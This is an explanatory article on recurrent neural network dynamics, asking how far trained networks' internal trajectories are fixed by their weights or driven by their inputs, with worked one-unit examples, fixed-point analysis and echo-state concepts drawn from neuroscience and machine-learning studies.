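# Are a trained recurrent network's internal trajectories fixed by its weights or driven by its inputs?

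## What does it mean to say that a trajectory is fixed by weights or driven by inputs?

A recurrent neural network is an artificial neural network with feedback connections, through which the activity of its units at one step affects their activity at the next. This feedback gives the network a short-term memory, which is why engineers have used such networks for sequential data such as speech, handwriting and time series (Ceni, 2021, *Interpreting multi-stable behaviour in input-driven recurrent neural networks*). Neuroscientists also use them as simplified models of brain circuits. In both fields, people describe a network's internal activity either as following a path set by its weights or as being pushed along by its inputs. These descriptions often answer different questions, even though they sound incompatible, and writing out the network's equations clears up much of the confusion.

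### The update rule

A simple recurrent network fits on one line:

x(t+1) = f(W x(t) + B u(t))

Here x(t) is the hidden state, a list of each unit's activity at step t. The input u(t) is what the network receives from outside at that step, such as a slice of sound or a sensor reading. The matrix W holds the recurrent weights, which are the strengths of the connections among the units, and the matrix B holds the input weights, which set how strongly the input affects each unit. The function f is usually S-shaped, like the hyperbolic tangent, and squashes each unit's total into a limited range. Applying the rule repeatedly produces a sequence of hidden states. This sequence is the trajectory, and it can be pictured as a path through a space with one axis per unit.

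Training adjusts the weights until the network does its task. Afterwards, in the cases considered here, the weights stay fixed and only the state and the input change. Published models often add terms to the update rule. *The Echo Index and multistability in input-driven recurrent neural networks* (Ceni, Ashwin and colleagues, 2020) includes a leak, which carries over part of the old state unchanged, and a connection that feeds the network's last output back into it. Neuroscientists tend to work in continuous time. *Computation Through Neural Population Dynamics* (Vyas, Golub and colleagues, 2020) uses dx/dt = f(x, u), where x lists the firing rates of all the recorded neurons and u is the external input to the circuit.

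Vyas and colleagues explain the idea with a frictionless pendulum, whose state consists of two numbers, position and velocity. When the pendulum is released, its state traces a loop in the plane of those two numbers, and a different release height gives a different loop. The flow field is the set of arrows showing, at every point in the plane, the direction and speed with which the state would move from there. A push with a finger moves the pendulum off its loop. When the push ends, the state follows the arrows again from wherever the push left it.

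The same picture works for a network. At each possible state x, an arrow runs from x to the next state, f(Wx + Bu). If the input is absent or constant, the arrows stay the same, and the motion along them is the network's autonomous dynamics, which is change that comes from the state itself through the recurrent weights. If the input varies, the arrows vary with it. A trajectory is input-driven if the inputs arriving at each step account for most of its changes.

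### Why the bare question has no answer

The weights, the starting state and the inputs together determine the trajectory. Ceni and colleagues point out that for any starting state and any input sequence, the update rule yields exactly one forward trajectory. None of the three determines it alone, and changing either the weights or the inputs while keeping the other fixed generally changes the trajectory.

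The distinction is clear in two extreme cases, which Seely, Kaufman and colleagues (2016) write as linear models in *Tensor Analysis Reveals Distinct Population Structure that Parallels the Different Computational Roles*. In the first, x(t) = B u(t), so the state depends only on the present input u(t), multiplied by the weights B. In the second, x(t+1) = A x(t), so there is no input, and the starting state and the recurrent weights A determine every later state. Nearly every network of interest has both terms, and the output alone may not show which one matters. A neuron whose firing rises and falls like a sine wave might be following an external signal of that shape, or be part of a circuit that oscillates by itself, or both.

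*How far neuroscience is from understanding brains* has a section headed "Are brains driven or autonomous?" As part of the evidence for autonomy, it cites an estimate that only 5 to 15% of the spikes in primary visual and auditory cortex carry information about the surroundings. It also notes that, strictly, a central nervous system generates all of its spikes itself, since brains have no direct contact with the world. These are two different senses of "intrinsic". In the second sense, all spikes in every brain are intrinsic whatever anyone measures, so an experiment can't test it.

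### Three questions that do have answers

One way to make the question precise is to measure how much of the variation in the next state, over many steps or trials, the current state accounts for and how much the current input accounts for. These fractions are called variance shares, and they describe one step at a time under whatever inputs the network happened to receive.

Another version of the question, the question of forgetting, is whether the network's starting state affects where it ends up. Suppose two copies of the network have the same weights and receive the same inputs, but start in different states. If they end up in the same state, the input history alone determines the present state, which is called the echo state property. *Dynamics, Complexity and Time Series Analysis* (2026) defines this property formally for input sequences that stretch back infinitely far, and requires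 the two copies to agree now. Some tasks need a network without this property. Ceni and colleagues give the example of a network that keeps a running total modulo N, beginning from a given number. It has to respond to the same list of additions in N different ways, depending on where it started.

The remaining version of the question is about reachability, meaning which states and paths any available input could produce with W fixed. Reachability concerns what the weights permit, not directly what the network did on a past run. Under ordinary inputs, a trajectory might depend almost entirely on the autonomous dynamics, even if a suitable input could move the state somewhere else entirely.

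### One unit, worked through

A network with a single unit and no squashing function is enough to pull the three apart. Its rule is

x(t+1) = a x(t) + u(t)

where the number a plays the part of W. Let the input be white noise: at every step a fresh random draw with mean zero and the same variance, unrelated to all earlier draws. Suppose also that a lies between 0 and 1 and that the network has been running for a long time, so that the variance of the state has settled to a constant, V.

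Because the new input is unrelated to the current state, the next state's variance is a²V from the current state plus the variance of the input. The total is again V, so the current state's share is a²V/V, or a². At a = 0.9, the current state accounts for 81% of the variance and the input for 19%. At a = 0.1, the current state's share is 1%. Penn State's *Time Series Basics* shows much the same relation in fitted data. It regresses a series on its own previous value and gets a slope of 0.543, whose square is 0.295, and the fitted model accounts for 29.7% of the variance.

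The value of a determines how quickly the unit forgets its starting state. If two copies of the unit start a distance d apart and receive the same inputs, the inputs cancel in the difference, so the gap shrinks to a·d after one step and aⁿ·d after n steps. After ten steps, 35% of the gap remains at a = 0.9, compared with one ten-billionth at a = 0.1.

Every state is reachable in one step, because the input u(t) = x* − a x(t) moves the state from x(t) to any chosen value x*. Choosing the input this way at every step makes the unit follow any desired path. For example, moving from 1 to −1 in one step takes an input of −1.9 when a = 0.9 and −1.1 when a = 0.1.

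| | a = 0.9 | a = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of next-state variance from the current state | 81% | 1% |
| Share from the current input | 19% | 99% |
| Part of the starting state left after ten steps | 35% | one ten-billionth |
| Paths that a free choice of input can force | any | any |

Three claims are all true of the unit in the column for a = 0.9. The state accounts for most of what happens next. The input history determines the state completely once the effect of the initial state has faded. The weight doesn't constrain the path at all.

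The first two claims look harder to reconcile than they are. Write the rule out over several steps and the state turns into a sum:

x(t) = aᵗ x(0) + u(t−1) + a u(t−2) + a² u(t−3) + …

Apart from the fading first term, the current state is made up of past inputs. So the 81% attributed to "the state" comes from earlier inputs, and the recurrent weight sets how quickly their effect fades. This is easy to forget when a paper attributes a large share to internal dynamics.

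A second trap is confusing the next state with the change in state. Subtracting x(t) from both sides of the rule gives the change, −(1−a) x(t) + u(t). The current state accounts for (1−a)/2 of the variance in this change, which is 5% at a = 0.9 and 45% at a = 0.1. So the unit whose next state depends more on its current state is also the one that moves less by itself. At a = 1, a unit would be a perfect accumulator, which keeps everything it has received and doesn't move until new input arrives. The definition of input-driven above concerns changes, so both units are input-driven, the slow one (a = 0.9) far more so. Anyone comparing two published percentages therefore needs to check whether each describes the next state or the change in state.

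### What the simple case leaves out

White noise is a convenient assumption, but most inputs, such as speech, images from a moving camera and the signals between brain areas, change gradually. If each input to the unit with a = 0.1 has a correlation of 0.9 with the one before it, a researcher who records only the state will find that the current state predicts 84% of the variance in the next one. That is slightly more than the true share in the slow unit, even though this unit has hardly any memory. The persistence comes from the input. *BRAID* (2025), which presents a method for modelling neural activity together with behaviour, warns that when external inputs are left out, their dynamics can be mistaken for intrinsic neural dynamics. Measuring the input only partly solves the problem. In this example, the state then accounts for 1% of the variance and the input for 83%, while the other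 16% comes from overlap between the two and can't be assigned to either.

The squashing function also makes the balance depend on how large the inputs are. If the single unit's total passes through a hyperbolic tangent and a = 0.9, then with no input, states at −0.5 and 0.5 lead to next states about 0.84 apart. With an input of 3, the next states are only 0.01 apart. The curve is almost flat there, so the same weight has almost no effect. *Encoding Sensory and Motor Patterns as Time-Invariant Trajectories in Recurrent Neural Networks* (2017) found this dependence in networks trained to tell digits apart. At intermediate input amplitudes, both the input and the internal dynamics shaped the trajectories. At the extreme, the inputs effectively cancelled the effect of the recurrent weights and made training useless. A variance share therefore describes a network together with a set of inputs,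 and researchers need to measure it again for inputs of another size.

Fewer paths are possible under realistic conditions. The single unit could follow any path because the input could take any value and acted directly on the whole state. If the input is limited to between −1 and 1, the unit with a = 0.9 can get no further than 10 from zero in the long run, and the one with a = 0.1 no further than about 1.1. Adding a second unit that receives no input of its own also rules out many paths, because its next value depends only on the current state and the input reaches it one step late, through the first unit. *InputDSA* (Huang, Ostrow and colleagues, 2026) defines a related property from control theory, controllability, as the ability of an input sequence to bring the state to arbitrary points in finite time. This is a weaker property than being able to follow any path.

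The analyst also has to decide what counts as an input. Ceni and colleagues treat the output that the network feeds back to itself as part of the recurrence, and combine its weights with W into an "effective recurrent matrix". *Analyzing the Dynamics of WSBM-based Echo State Networks using InputDSA* (2026) studies networks in agents that learn by reward, where the input at each step includes the agent's previous action, the new observation and the last reward. Both choices are defensible, but they mean that a loop through the network's own output counts as dynamics in one analysis and as input in the other. The problem is worse for a brain region, because most of its input comes from other parts of the same brain, and including more of those parts in the system being studied turns some of that input into internal dynamics.

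The balance can also shift within a second or so. Luo, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Transitions in dynamical regime and neural mode during perceptual decisions*, trained rats to listen to randomly timed clicks from the left and right and then turn to the side with more clicks. They recorded from hundreds of neurons at once in the frontal cortex and striatum, and fitted a model in which a function F moves a low-dimensional decision state z, given click input u. The autonomous part is F(z, 0), the motion without a click. The input part is F(z, u) − F(z, 0), the motion a click adds. The random timing helped because activity just after a click could be used to estimate the input part, and activity in the gaps between clicks to estimate the autonomous part.

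Early in a trial, the clicks dominated the motion, and the autonomous dynamics were slow in every direction of the fitted space, much like the unit with a close to 1. Later, the autonomous dynamics dominated and the trajectory turned sharply. Luo and colleagues interpret the switch as the moment when the animal commits to a choice. When they checked this against behaviour, clicks that came after the estimated moment did not affect the decision. Because u stands for the clicks in this analysis, "autonomous" means that the clicks were not driving the activity. The analysis does not establish what input the recorded regions were receiving from the rest of the brain.

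### Why researchers ask

Training specifies which outputs a network should produce but not how it should produce them. Sussillo and Barak, in *Opening the Black Box*, give this as the reason why trained recurrent networks are so often black boxes. If the recurrent weights mostly determine the trajectory, the place to start an analysis is the flow field, for instance its fixed points, the states that the network does not leave while its input stays constant. If the inputs mostly determine it, studying W may reveal little, and the mechanism is more likely to lie in B or in whatever computes u. The wider problem is how to tell whether two networks use the same internal process. *Beyond Geometry*, by Ostrow, Eisen and colleagues, describes this problem as one that neuroscience shares with mechanistic interpretability, the study of how artificial networks perform their computations.

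The longest dispute of this kind in neuroscience concerns the motor cortex, the brain area that controls movement. Seely and colleagues describe two camps. One holds that activity there reflects external variables, such as the direction of a reach or the force of a muscle, and has spent years working out which ones. The other holds that internal dynamics largely generate the activity. If the second camp is right, the present neural state should determine the next one in a consistent way across different reaches. If the activity instead encodes muscle commands, there is no reason to expect this, because muscle activity does not generally follow a single flow field across reaches.

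Neural recordings sometimes fit both accounts. *Inferring context-dependent computations through linear approximations of prefrontal cortex dynamics* examined how the prefrontal cortex changes its computation when a task's context changes. The data were explained both by a model in which context alters the input weights and by one in which it alters the recurrent dynamics. The two models would respond differently to a disturbance of the activity or of the inputs, so an experimenter could use such a disturbance to choose between them.

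The question is easier to test in artificial networks, because every unit and every input can be observed. *InputDSA* (Huang and Rajan, 2026), a plain-language account of the method, reports on 15 simulated flies, each a recurrent network that had learned by trial and error to find the source of an odour in a windy arena. Huang and Rajan fitted each network with a linear model that has one matrix for the intrinsic dynamics and another for the effect of the inputs, then compared the five best flies with five that failed. The input-driven dynamics clearly differed between the two groups, and the wind and the odour had a stronger and more direct effect on the state in the successful flies. The intrinsic dynamics did not differ significantly, although memory might be expected to matter because an odour plume is patchy and a fly often loses it. Five networks per group is a small sample and a linear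 fit is an approximation, but the result suggests examining the input weights before the recurrent ones to find out why some networks failed.

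## What would the weights do if the input stood still?

Holding the input constant leaves only the autonomous dynamics, so it is an obvious first experiment on a trained network. But a network of 100 units has a flow field in 100 dimensions, which is impossible to draw. In 2013, Sussillo and Barak proposed examining only the places where the state stops or nearly stops. Near these places, the network behaves almost like a linear system, which is easy to solve.

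### Finding the places where the state stops

Write F(x, u) for the whole update rule, so that a network in state x with input u moves next to F(x, u). Choose one input and hold it there. The step that the network would take from x is F(x, u) − x, and half the squared length of that step is

q(x) = ½ |F(x, u) − x|²

This quantity, q, is zero at a fixed point and larger where the state would move faster. Sussillo and Barak worked in continuous time, using the rate of change dx/dt instead of the step, and compared q to kinetic energy because it is half of a squared speed. *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026) gives the discrete-time version used here.

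To start the search, a researcher runs the network on its task, stores the states it passes through, and picks many of them at random. From each one, an optimisation routine adjusts x in small steps to lower q until it can get no lower. The network isn't running during this stage, so the routine follows whatever path lowers q, even against the arrows. Starting from visited states keeps the search in the region that the task uses, and many starts are needed because q usually has many separate low points.

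Letting a network run often brings it to a stable fixed point, and running its equations backwards leads to points that are unstable in every direction. Neither procedure finds a saddle, a fixed point that attracts the state along some directions and repels it along others. Minimising q can find all three kinds of fixed point because the search can move against the network's dynamics.

If the routine halts with q at practically zero, it has found a fixed point. The result is a slow point if the routine instead halts at a local minimum where q is small but not zero, or if the researcher stops it once q drops below a chosen threshold. Sussillo and Barak kept slow points deliberately, and built a two-variable example to show why. When they changed one constant until two fixed points merged and vanished, trajectories still funnelled through the spot where the pair had been and slowed down there.

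The remaining step is to compute the Jacobian at each point, the matrix that describes how a small change in each unit affects the next value of every unit. A small displacement along one of its eigenvectors stays on the same line, and the eigenvalue is the factor by which the displacement is multiplied at each step. The displacement shrinks if the eigenvalue is smaller than 1 in size and grows if it is larger. Eigenvalues can also come in complex pairs, and the displacement then rotates as it grows or shrinks. A fixed point where every small displacement shrinks is a point attractor. In continuous-time models, the eigenvalues are growth rates instead of factors, so the dividing line is 0 instead of 1.

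All of this holds only near the fixed point. Pollock (2020) points out in a recorded tutorial, *Linear Analysis of RNN Dynamics*, that the linear description of an unstable point predicts endless exponential growth, whereas the real state soon curves away towards something else.

### One unit with two resting states

Take a single unit with no input and the rule

x(t+1) = tanh(2x(t))

A fixed point satisfies x = tanh(2x), which has three solutions, 0 and about ±0.96. With one unit, the Jacobian is the slope of tanh(2x), which equals 2(1 − x²) at a fixed point. At 0 the slope is 2, so a small displacement roughly doubles at every step and the point is unstable. At ±0.96 the slope is about 0.17, so a small displacement shrinks to about a sixth of its size at every step and both points are stable.

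Starting at 0.1, the unit passes through 0.20, 0.38, 0.64, 0.85 and 0.94 and settles at 0.96. Starting at −0.1, it settles at −0.96 in the same way. Running the unit will never reveal the fixed point at 0 unless it starts exactly there. A routine that minimises q from 0.1 instead moves down to 0, because the steps get smaller in that direction. The example also supports Pollock's warning, because doubling would take 0.1 to 102 after ten steps, but the unit never goes above 1.

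The two resting states exist because the recurrent weight is large enough. With a weight of 0.9 instead of 2, the only fixed point is 0, and the unit returns to it from any starting state.

Suppose the unit is resting at −0.96 and an input u arrives for one step, so that the rule for that step is tanh(2x + u). A pulse of 1.5 lifts the unit to −0.39, and it then falls back to −0.96. A pulse of 3 lifts it to 0.80, and it then climbs to 0.96 and stays there. The threshold is a pulse of about 1.92, which would put the unit on the unstable point at 0. The unit can therefore store one bit. The weight determines that there are two stable values and where they lie, and past inputs determine which one the unit holds.

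### Eight memories in a thousand units

Sussillo and Barak found the same arrangement in a network of 1,000 units that nobody had designed to have it. Its three inputs were usually silent but occasionally delivered a brief pulse of +1 or −1. Each of its three outputs had to hold the sign of the last pulse on its own input and ignore the other two inputs. This 3-bit flip-flop task requires eight memories, one for each combination of signs. Training adjusted only the output weights, but the outputs fed back into the network, so the recurrence changed as well.

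They started 600 searches from states collected during every possible transition between memories. They left the input out of q, which is reasonable here because the network normally receives no input between pulses. The searches found 26 distinct fixed points. Eight were attractors, one for each memory. Two had four unstable directions each and no obvious function. The other 16 were saddles with one unstable direction and 999 stable ones.

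States from a large region approach a saddle of this sort along its many stable directions, then leave along its one unstable direction towards one attractor or the other. To check that the network used its saddles, Sussillo and Barak studied the switch from (−1, −1, −1) to (1, −1, −1), raising the size of the relevant pulse from 0 to 1 in small increments. Larger pulses brought the trajectory closer to the saddle, until at some size the network switched to the new memory. This is stronger evidence than a picture of saddles between attractors, because it ties a particular saddle to a particular change of memory.

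Some pairs of attractors had more than one saddle between them. Networks designed by hand to store eight patterns have no extra saddles, so the extra ones here are probably a by-product of training.

Two copies of the flip-flop network that start with different memories and receive no pulses stay different indefinitely, so the echo state property fails for those inputs. Once every input line has delivered a pulse, both copies hold the same three bits and the starting state no longer matters. A variance share would depend heavily on how often pulses come. If they are rare, the state is constant most of the time, and the current state predicts the next one almost perfectly even though every change of memory needs an input.

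A network with discrete memories doesn't necessarily contain point attractors, so researchers have to check for them. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) reports trained networks that kept discrete memories without point attractors, although *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* describes networks trained on the same task as generally converging on equivalent fixed-point structures.

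### Lines, sheets and loops

Some tasks require remembering a quantity that varies continuously, such as the amount of evidence so far. If each value has its own attractor, neighboring attractors must be very close together, and in the limit they form a line of fixed points called a line attractor. Nearby states move toward the line but have no tendency to move along it, because the eigenvalue in that direction is exactly at the boundary between growth and shrinkage. An input can move the state along the line, and the state stays at its new position when the input stops.

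Sussillo and Barak trained a network of 100 units on a task that needs two such quantities at once. Pulses of varying size arrived at random times, and the network had to output the average of the last two. They found a two-dimensional sheet of slow points, with almost no motion along the sheet and fast decay towards it from the other 98 directions. Only two points on the sheet were true fixed points. The drift along it showed up in simulations that lasted 1,000 seconds, but a normal run took about 30 seconds, so the drift was too slow to matter for the task.

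To test how much of the computation the slow points explained, they then replaced the network with a series of linear systems, using at each moment the one that belonged to the nearest slow point. The replacement stored a new pulse well, with a mean squared error of 0.0067, or a typical error of about 0.08. It moved the previous pulse into the place of the older one only roughly, with a mean squared error of 0.074, or a typical error of about 0.27.

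Almost any change to the weights breaks up exact lines and sheets. *Back to the continuous attractor* argues that this matters less than it seems to, because a slow surface survives the break-up and the size of the weight change limits how fast the state drifts along it, which bounds the memory error. In an earlier test consistent with this, Sussillo and Barak added random noise to the recurrent weights of the averaging network. The sheet stayed in roughly the same place, and although the state drifted faster everywhere on it, the network still did the task with a mean squared error below 0.01.

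A network can also keep moving forever under a constant input, for example by following a limit cycle, which is a closed loop that nearby trajectories approach. Sussillo and Barak trained a network of 200 units to produce a sine wave at any of 51 frequencies, with a constant input to select the frequency. This time they included the input in q. For each of the 51 input values, they found a fixed point in the middle of the loop, with two unstable directions along which the state spiralled outwards. The rotation speed they calculated from the Jacobian at the fixed point agreed closely with the target frequency in all 51 cases, even though the state was circling some distance away from that point.

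None of the 51 fixed points that explain what the network does existed without the input, so a search at zero input would have missed them all. The recurrent weights were the same at every frequency, but each frequency had a different flow field.

### When the input keeps changing

The sine-wave network was an easy case because its input stayed constant within each run. Most inputs vary, but a map of fixed points applies to one constant input value. The single unit from earlier shows how much a small input can change the map. The table gives the fixed points of x(t+1) = tanh(2x(t) + u), with the slope at each in brackets.

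| Constant input u | Lower stable point | Unstable point | Upper stable point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.96 (0.17) | 0 (2) | 0.96 (0.17) |
| 0.3 | −0.91 (0.35) | −0.31 (1.81) | 0.98 (0.09) |

A small constant input hardly moves the stable points, but it shifts the boundary between them. A unit that starts at −0.2 settles at −0.96 with no input and at 0.98 with an input of 0.3. A large enough constant input removes one of the stable points. Sussillo and Barak recognized this limit and listed the analysis of time-varying inputs as future work.

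Sanchez-Karhunen, Quesada-Moreno and Gutiérrez-Naranjo (2026), in *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem*, faced the problem when they trained small recurrent networks to sort requests to a voice assistant into seven intents, such as asking for the weather or playing music. The networks read one new word at each step, and only the state after the last word was used to choose the intent.

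Their starting point was an approximation with two Jacobians. Close to a chosen state and input, the next state is roughly

F(x, u) + J_rec Δx + J_inp Δu

where Δx and Δu are small departures from the chosen state and input. The recurrent Jacobian J_rec gives the effect of a change in the state, and the input Jacobian J_inp the effect of a change in the word. For the single unit without input, they are 2 and 1 at the unstable point, and 0.17 and 0.08 at either stable point. Both are small at the stable points, where the tanh curve is nearly flat, so a unit that has settled is hard for either to move.

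For varying inputs, Sanchez-Karhunen and colleagues describe finding the fixed points under a constant input, linearising around them, and then examining how real inputs deflect the state. Their fixed-point analysis holds the input at zero, which removes the input Jacobian from the equation. They started their search from more than 25,000 states that test sentences had produced, and accepted points where q was below 10⁻⁸, which means the state would move by less than 0.00014 per step. *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026), which also set input and noise to zero, used only six starting states for each rhythm but a stricter threshold of 10⁻¹⁰. A stricter threshold makes each accepted point more trustworthy, but the search can still miss fixed points that other starting states would have led to.

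In each of the four network designs that Sanchez-Karhunen and colleagues list, the search found three to five attractors and four to 16 saddles. The final states of the sentences formed seven clusters, one for each intent, so at least two intents in every design had no attractor of their own. In one design with 16 units, the attractors lay at an average distance of 4.71 from the origin, where every sentence starts, and the cluster centres at 4.75. That suggests the zero-input map is related to where sentences end up, but three attractors can't account for seven destinations. The words must also help determine the final state, or the sentences must stop before the state has settled, or both.

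The saddles are harder to interpret. Sanchez-Karhunen and colleagues take those with several unstable directions as a sign that sentences pass through a hierarchy of critical points, but finding saddles at zero input does not establish that any sentence comes near one. In the flip-flop experiment, the researchers tested this directly by scaling a pulse and watching the trajectory approach the saddle. One could try a similar test with sentences by blending the vectors of two words.

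### Noise that the map leaves out

The zero-input map gives the wrong idea of the mechanism in the networks from *Mechanistic Interpretability of RNNs emulating Hidden Markov Models* (Torre, Viscione and colleagues, 2025). A hidden Markov model is a statistical model that jumps at random among a few unseen states, each with its own odds of producing each output. Neuroscientists use such models to describe animals' spontaneous behaviour as a series of distinct modes. Torre and colleagues trained recurrent networks to produce outputs with the same statistics as a hidden Markov model's. The networks' only input was random noise, drawn afresh at every step.

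When Torre and colleagues switched off the noise, every trajectory ran to a single fixed point, so the noise was not moving the network between separate attractors for each hidden state of the Markov model. With the noise on, the network's state moved in one direction around a closed loop, slowing in regions where one output dominated and crossing quickly between them. The loop's radius grew in proportion to the variance of the noise. Networks trained on more complicated hidden Markov models had several such loops joined together.

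The researchers started 30 trajectories from the same state and gave them identical, partly different or entirely different noise. When the starting state was in a slow region, different noise drove the trajectories apart, and some crossed over while others fell back. When the starting state was already on its way across, the trajectories stayed close together whatever the noise. In these networks, the input largely determines when a crossing starts, and the recurrent weights determine its route. A single percentage for the whole run would average over these two different situations.

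In a network trained on a two-state model, Torre and colleagues traced the crossings to six units in two groups of three. These units are silent in the slow region but close to their firing threshold at its edge, where a small fluctuation can turn them on. Two larger groups of units accumulate noise and pass it to these six. Silencing the six units trapped the state in its current slow region, and so did cutting off the noise that reached them through the larger groups. Doubling their activity made the state overshoot. Comparable changes to other units left the switching intact. This is good causal evidence, although the models the networks were trained on were simple, with symmetric transitions and only two or three kinds of output.

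The noise averaged zero, so replacing it with its average gives the zero-input map again, with its one fixed point. The size of the fluctuations keeps the loop going, and freezing the input removes them. Torre and colleagues accordingly found that linearising around the fixed point offered "limited insight". Noise complicates the analysis even where it plays a smaller part. *Paradoxical noise preference in RNNs* (2026) notes that a network with continuing noise has no true fixed points, uses the average state near each attractor instead, and finds that noise shifts that average.

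### Recomputing the map

The standard reply to the objection about varying inputs is to compute a new map whenever the input changes. This is easy in many laboratory tasks because the input is steady within each phase. *Association-sensory spatiotemporal hierarchy and functional gradient-regularised recurrent neural network* (2025) took 1,000 states from each of two memory periods in its task and searched for slow points with the input set to its actual value in those periods. The resulting map describes a condition that occurs while the network performs the task.

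In *Data-Driven Reduced Modeling of Recurrent Neural Networks*, Marraffa, Krause and colleagues (2025) also tracked how the map deforms from one input to the next. They studied a well-known network of 100 units that receives two sensory signals and a cue for which one is relevant, and reports whether that signal is positive or negative. The usual explanation is a line attractor, along which the state moves as evidence accumulates. Marraffa and colleagues replaced the 100 units with a model that has one coordinate, the position along a curve through the state space, and a fifth-degree polynomial that gives the speed at each position.

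Before the signals arrive, nearby states move towards a single stable point. The supposed line of fixed points is the stretch of curve along which the state moves slowly towards that point. Once the signals are on, the curve has two stable points, one for each answer, and an unstable point between them. Changing the relevant signal moves the unstable point along the curve, much as an input of 0.3 did in the single unit. The answer depends on which side of the unstable point the state starts on.

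For one weak positive signal that Marraffa and colleagues examined, the push along the curve pointed towards the wrong answer. The network still settled on the correct answer because its starting state lay on the correct side of the boundary. The researchers conclude that the average input acts here as a parameter that sets the geometry of the flow.

Unlike a list of slow points, the reduced model needs no arbitrary threshold for what counts as slow, and it can cover a region with several fixed points, which no single linear approximation can. But it needs a known steady state to build from, and it treats the input as constant within each phase and the noise as a small disturbance.

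Recomputing the map works, then, when the input stays near one value long enough for the state to settle and fluctuates only slightly around that value. The settling time depends on the eigenvalues. At a stable point with a slope of 0.17, only 3% of a displacement remains after two steps. With a slope of 0.9, it takes 22 steps to get below 10%, so an input that changes every five steps gives the first network time to settle but not the second. The noise-driven networks of Torre and colleagues meet neither condition. Sentences don't give the state time to settle, because each word lasts a single step. One could compute a separate map for every word in the vocabulary, but each map would apply for only one step at a time.

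When inputs change this fast, it makes more sense to compute Jacobians at the states the network visits, using the input it receives at that moment, than at fixed points it never gets near. Torre and colleagues did this along their loops. The number of unstable directions was lowest in the slow regions and peaked at their edges, where the noise could start a crossing.

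## How can an input change the path while the weights stay the same?

A trained network has a different flow field for every value of its input, so changing the input can redirect the state without any change to the weights. This can happen in three main ways. A brief input can push the state across the boundary between two attractors, as the pulses did in the flip-flop network, and the original flow field then carries it to the other attractor. A sustained input can reshape the flow field and even create or remove attractors. A strong input can also outweigh the current state so much that the starting state no longer affects the path. The single unit with a self-weight of 2 is simple enough to show all three.

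### Removing a resting state

With a constant input u, a fixed point of the unit satisfies x = tanh(2x + u). Applying the inverse of tanh to both sides gives the input that would make any chosen x a fixed point:

u = artanh(x) − 2x

As x goes from −1 to 1, the right-hand side climbs from far below zero to a peak, falls to a trough and climbs again. Any input between the trough and the peak therefore has three fixed points, and any input outside that range has only one. The derivative is zero at the peak and the trough:

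1/(1 − x²) − 2 = 0, so x² = ½ and x ≈ ±0.71

Putting x = −0.71 into the formula gives a peak of about 0.53, and x = 0.71 gives a trough of about −0.53. Two stable fixed points exist only while |u| is below 0.53. As u rises towards that value, the lower stable fixed point and the unstable one move closer together. They merge at x = −0.71, where the slope 2(1 − x²) is 1, and for larger inputs neither exists. This merger is called a fold bifurcation, one of several ways the number or stability of fixed points can change.

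The weights therefore only partly fix the outcome. The self-weight sets the threshold of 0.53 and the resting states for each input. Where the unit settles under a constant input depends on its starting state if the input is weaker than the threshold, and on the input's sign if it is stronger. A larger self-weight makes the memory harder to erase. The same calculation gives a threshold of 1.30 for a self-weight of 3, but only 0.0007 for a self-weight of 1.01.

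An input above the threshold also has to last long enough to switch the unit's state. Suppose the unit is resting at −0.96 and receives an input of 0.6. If the input stops after 11 steps, the state has reached −0.15 and falls back to −0.96. If it stops after 12 steps, the state has reached 0.30 and continues to 0.96. The state spends most of these steps near −0.71, where the two fixed points used to be and where it moves by only about 0.03 per step. A one-step pulse has to exceed 1.92 to switch the state.

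### Whether the starting state matters

A recurrent network has the echo state property when the input history alone determines its present state. Researchers originally defined the property for a whole range of input values, but Ceni and colleagues object that sequences from the same range can have extremely different effects, so they define it for one particular input sequence. The network has the property for that sequence if exactly one series of states, running from the infinite past to the infinite future, satisfies the update rule. Under this definition, a network can have the property for one sequence and lack it for another without any change to its weights.

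The weights alone can sometimes guarantee the echo state property, meaning that the network gradually forgets its starting state. In a tanh network without output feedback, the property holds for every input if multiplying by the recurrent matrix shrinks the difference between any two states. For a single unit, this means a self-weight between −1 and 1, so a self-weight of 2 gives no such guarantee.

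A system can satisfy this definition and still end up in different states under the same input, depending on where it starts. Ceni and colleagues illustrate this with a one-unit system whose input draws every state towards zero until a certain moment, then pushes states away from zero. Only a state that has always been zero fits the whole input history, so the system formally has the echo state property. But if it starts after that moment from any nonzero state, it goes to one of two other values.

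A more practical measure is the conditional Lyapunov exponent, the average growth rate of a small difference between two copies of a network that receive the same input. If the copies start a tiny distance d₀ apart and are dₙ apart after n steps, the exponent is

λ = (1/n) ln(dₙ/d₀)

for very small d₀ and very large n. The difference shrinks if λ is negative and grows if λ is positive. The exponent is "conditional" because it applies to a particular input. For the tanh unit, each step multiplies the difference by 2(1 − x²), where x is the new state, so λ is the average logarithm of that factor. In a larger network, the factor is the recurrent Jacobian at each state along the path, and the largest exponent describes the direction in which differences grow fastest.

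For each of four input sequences, the table shows the tanh unit's exponent and its number of stable responses, which are the different paths the unit can settle into under the same input.

| Input to the unit with self-weight 2 | Stable responses | Exponent along them |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | −1.8 |
| Constant 0.6 | 1 | −3.1 |
| +1 and −1, alternating every step | 2 | −1.5 |
| +1 and −1, alternating every ten steps | 1 | −2.2 |

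All four exponents are negative, but two of the sequences allow two responses. A negative exponent shows that nearby copies converge, but it doesn't rule out another stable path elsewhere. Testing for the echo state property therefore requires copies that start far apart as well as close together.

The order and duration of the inputs matter as well as their size. The last two rows use the same input values, both beyond the threshold of 0.53. When the values alternate every step, neither lasts long enough to carry the state across, so one response moves between −0.75 and −0.99 and the other between 0.75 and 0.99. When each value lasts ten steps, two copies started on opposite sides become practically identical within the first ten steps.

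### Counting the stable responses

Ceni and colleagues call the number of stable responses the echo index. A response counts only if it attracts a neighbourhood of states at a rate that doesn't fade over time, and the responses must stay apart from each other. Together they must attract almost every starting state. Otherwise the index is undefined, as when some starting states lead to chaos. Apart from unusual cases like the one-unit system above, an echo index of 1 corresponds to the echo state property.

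One experiment tested how the index depends on the input, using a tanh unit whose self-weight was fixed at 1.01 throughout. The unit received a random input sequence scaled to three different sizes, and started from ten different states at each size. With inputs of up to 0.0006, just below the threshold of 0.0007, the unit had two stable responses. With inputs of up to 0.01, it had one, which switched irregularly between the neighbourhoods of the two former resting states. With inputs of up to 0.05, the single response wandered around zero.

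Below the threshold, there are always two responses, as the unit with self-weight 2 illustrates. If its state is above 0.71, inputs weaker than 0.53 keep it above 0.71, whatever their order. Likewise, they keep a state below −0.71 below that value. Above the threshold, the index may or may not drop to 1, as the two alternating sequences show.

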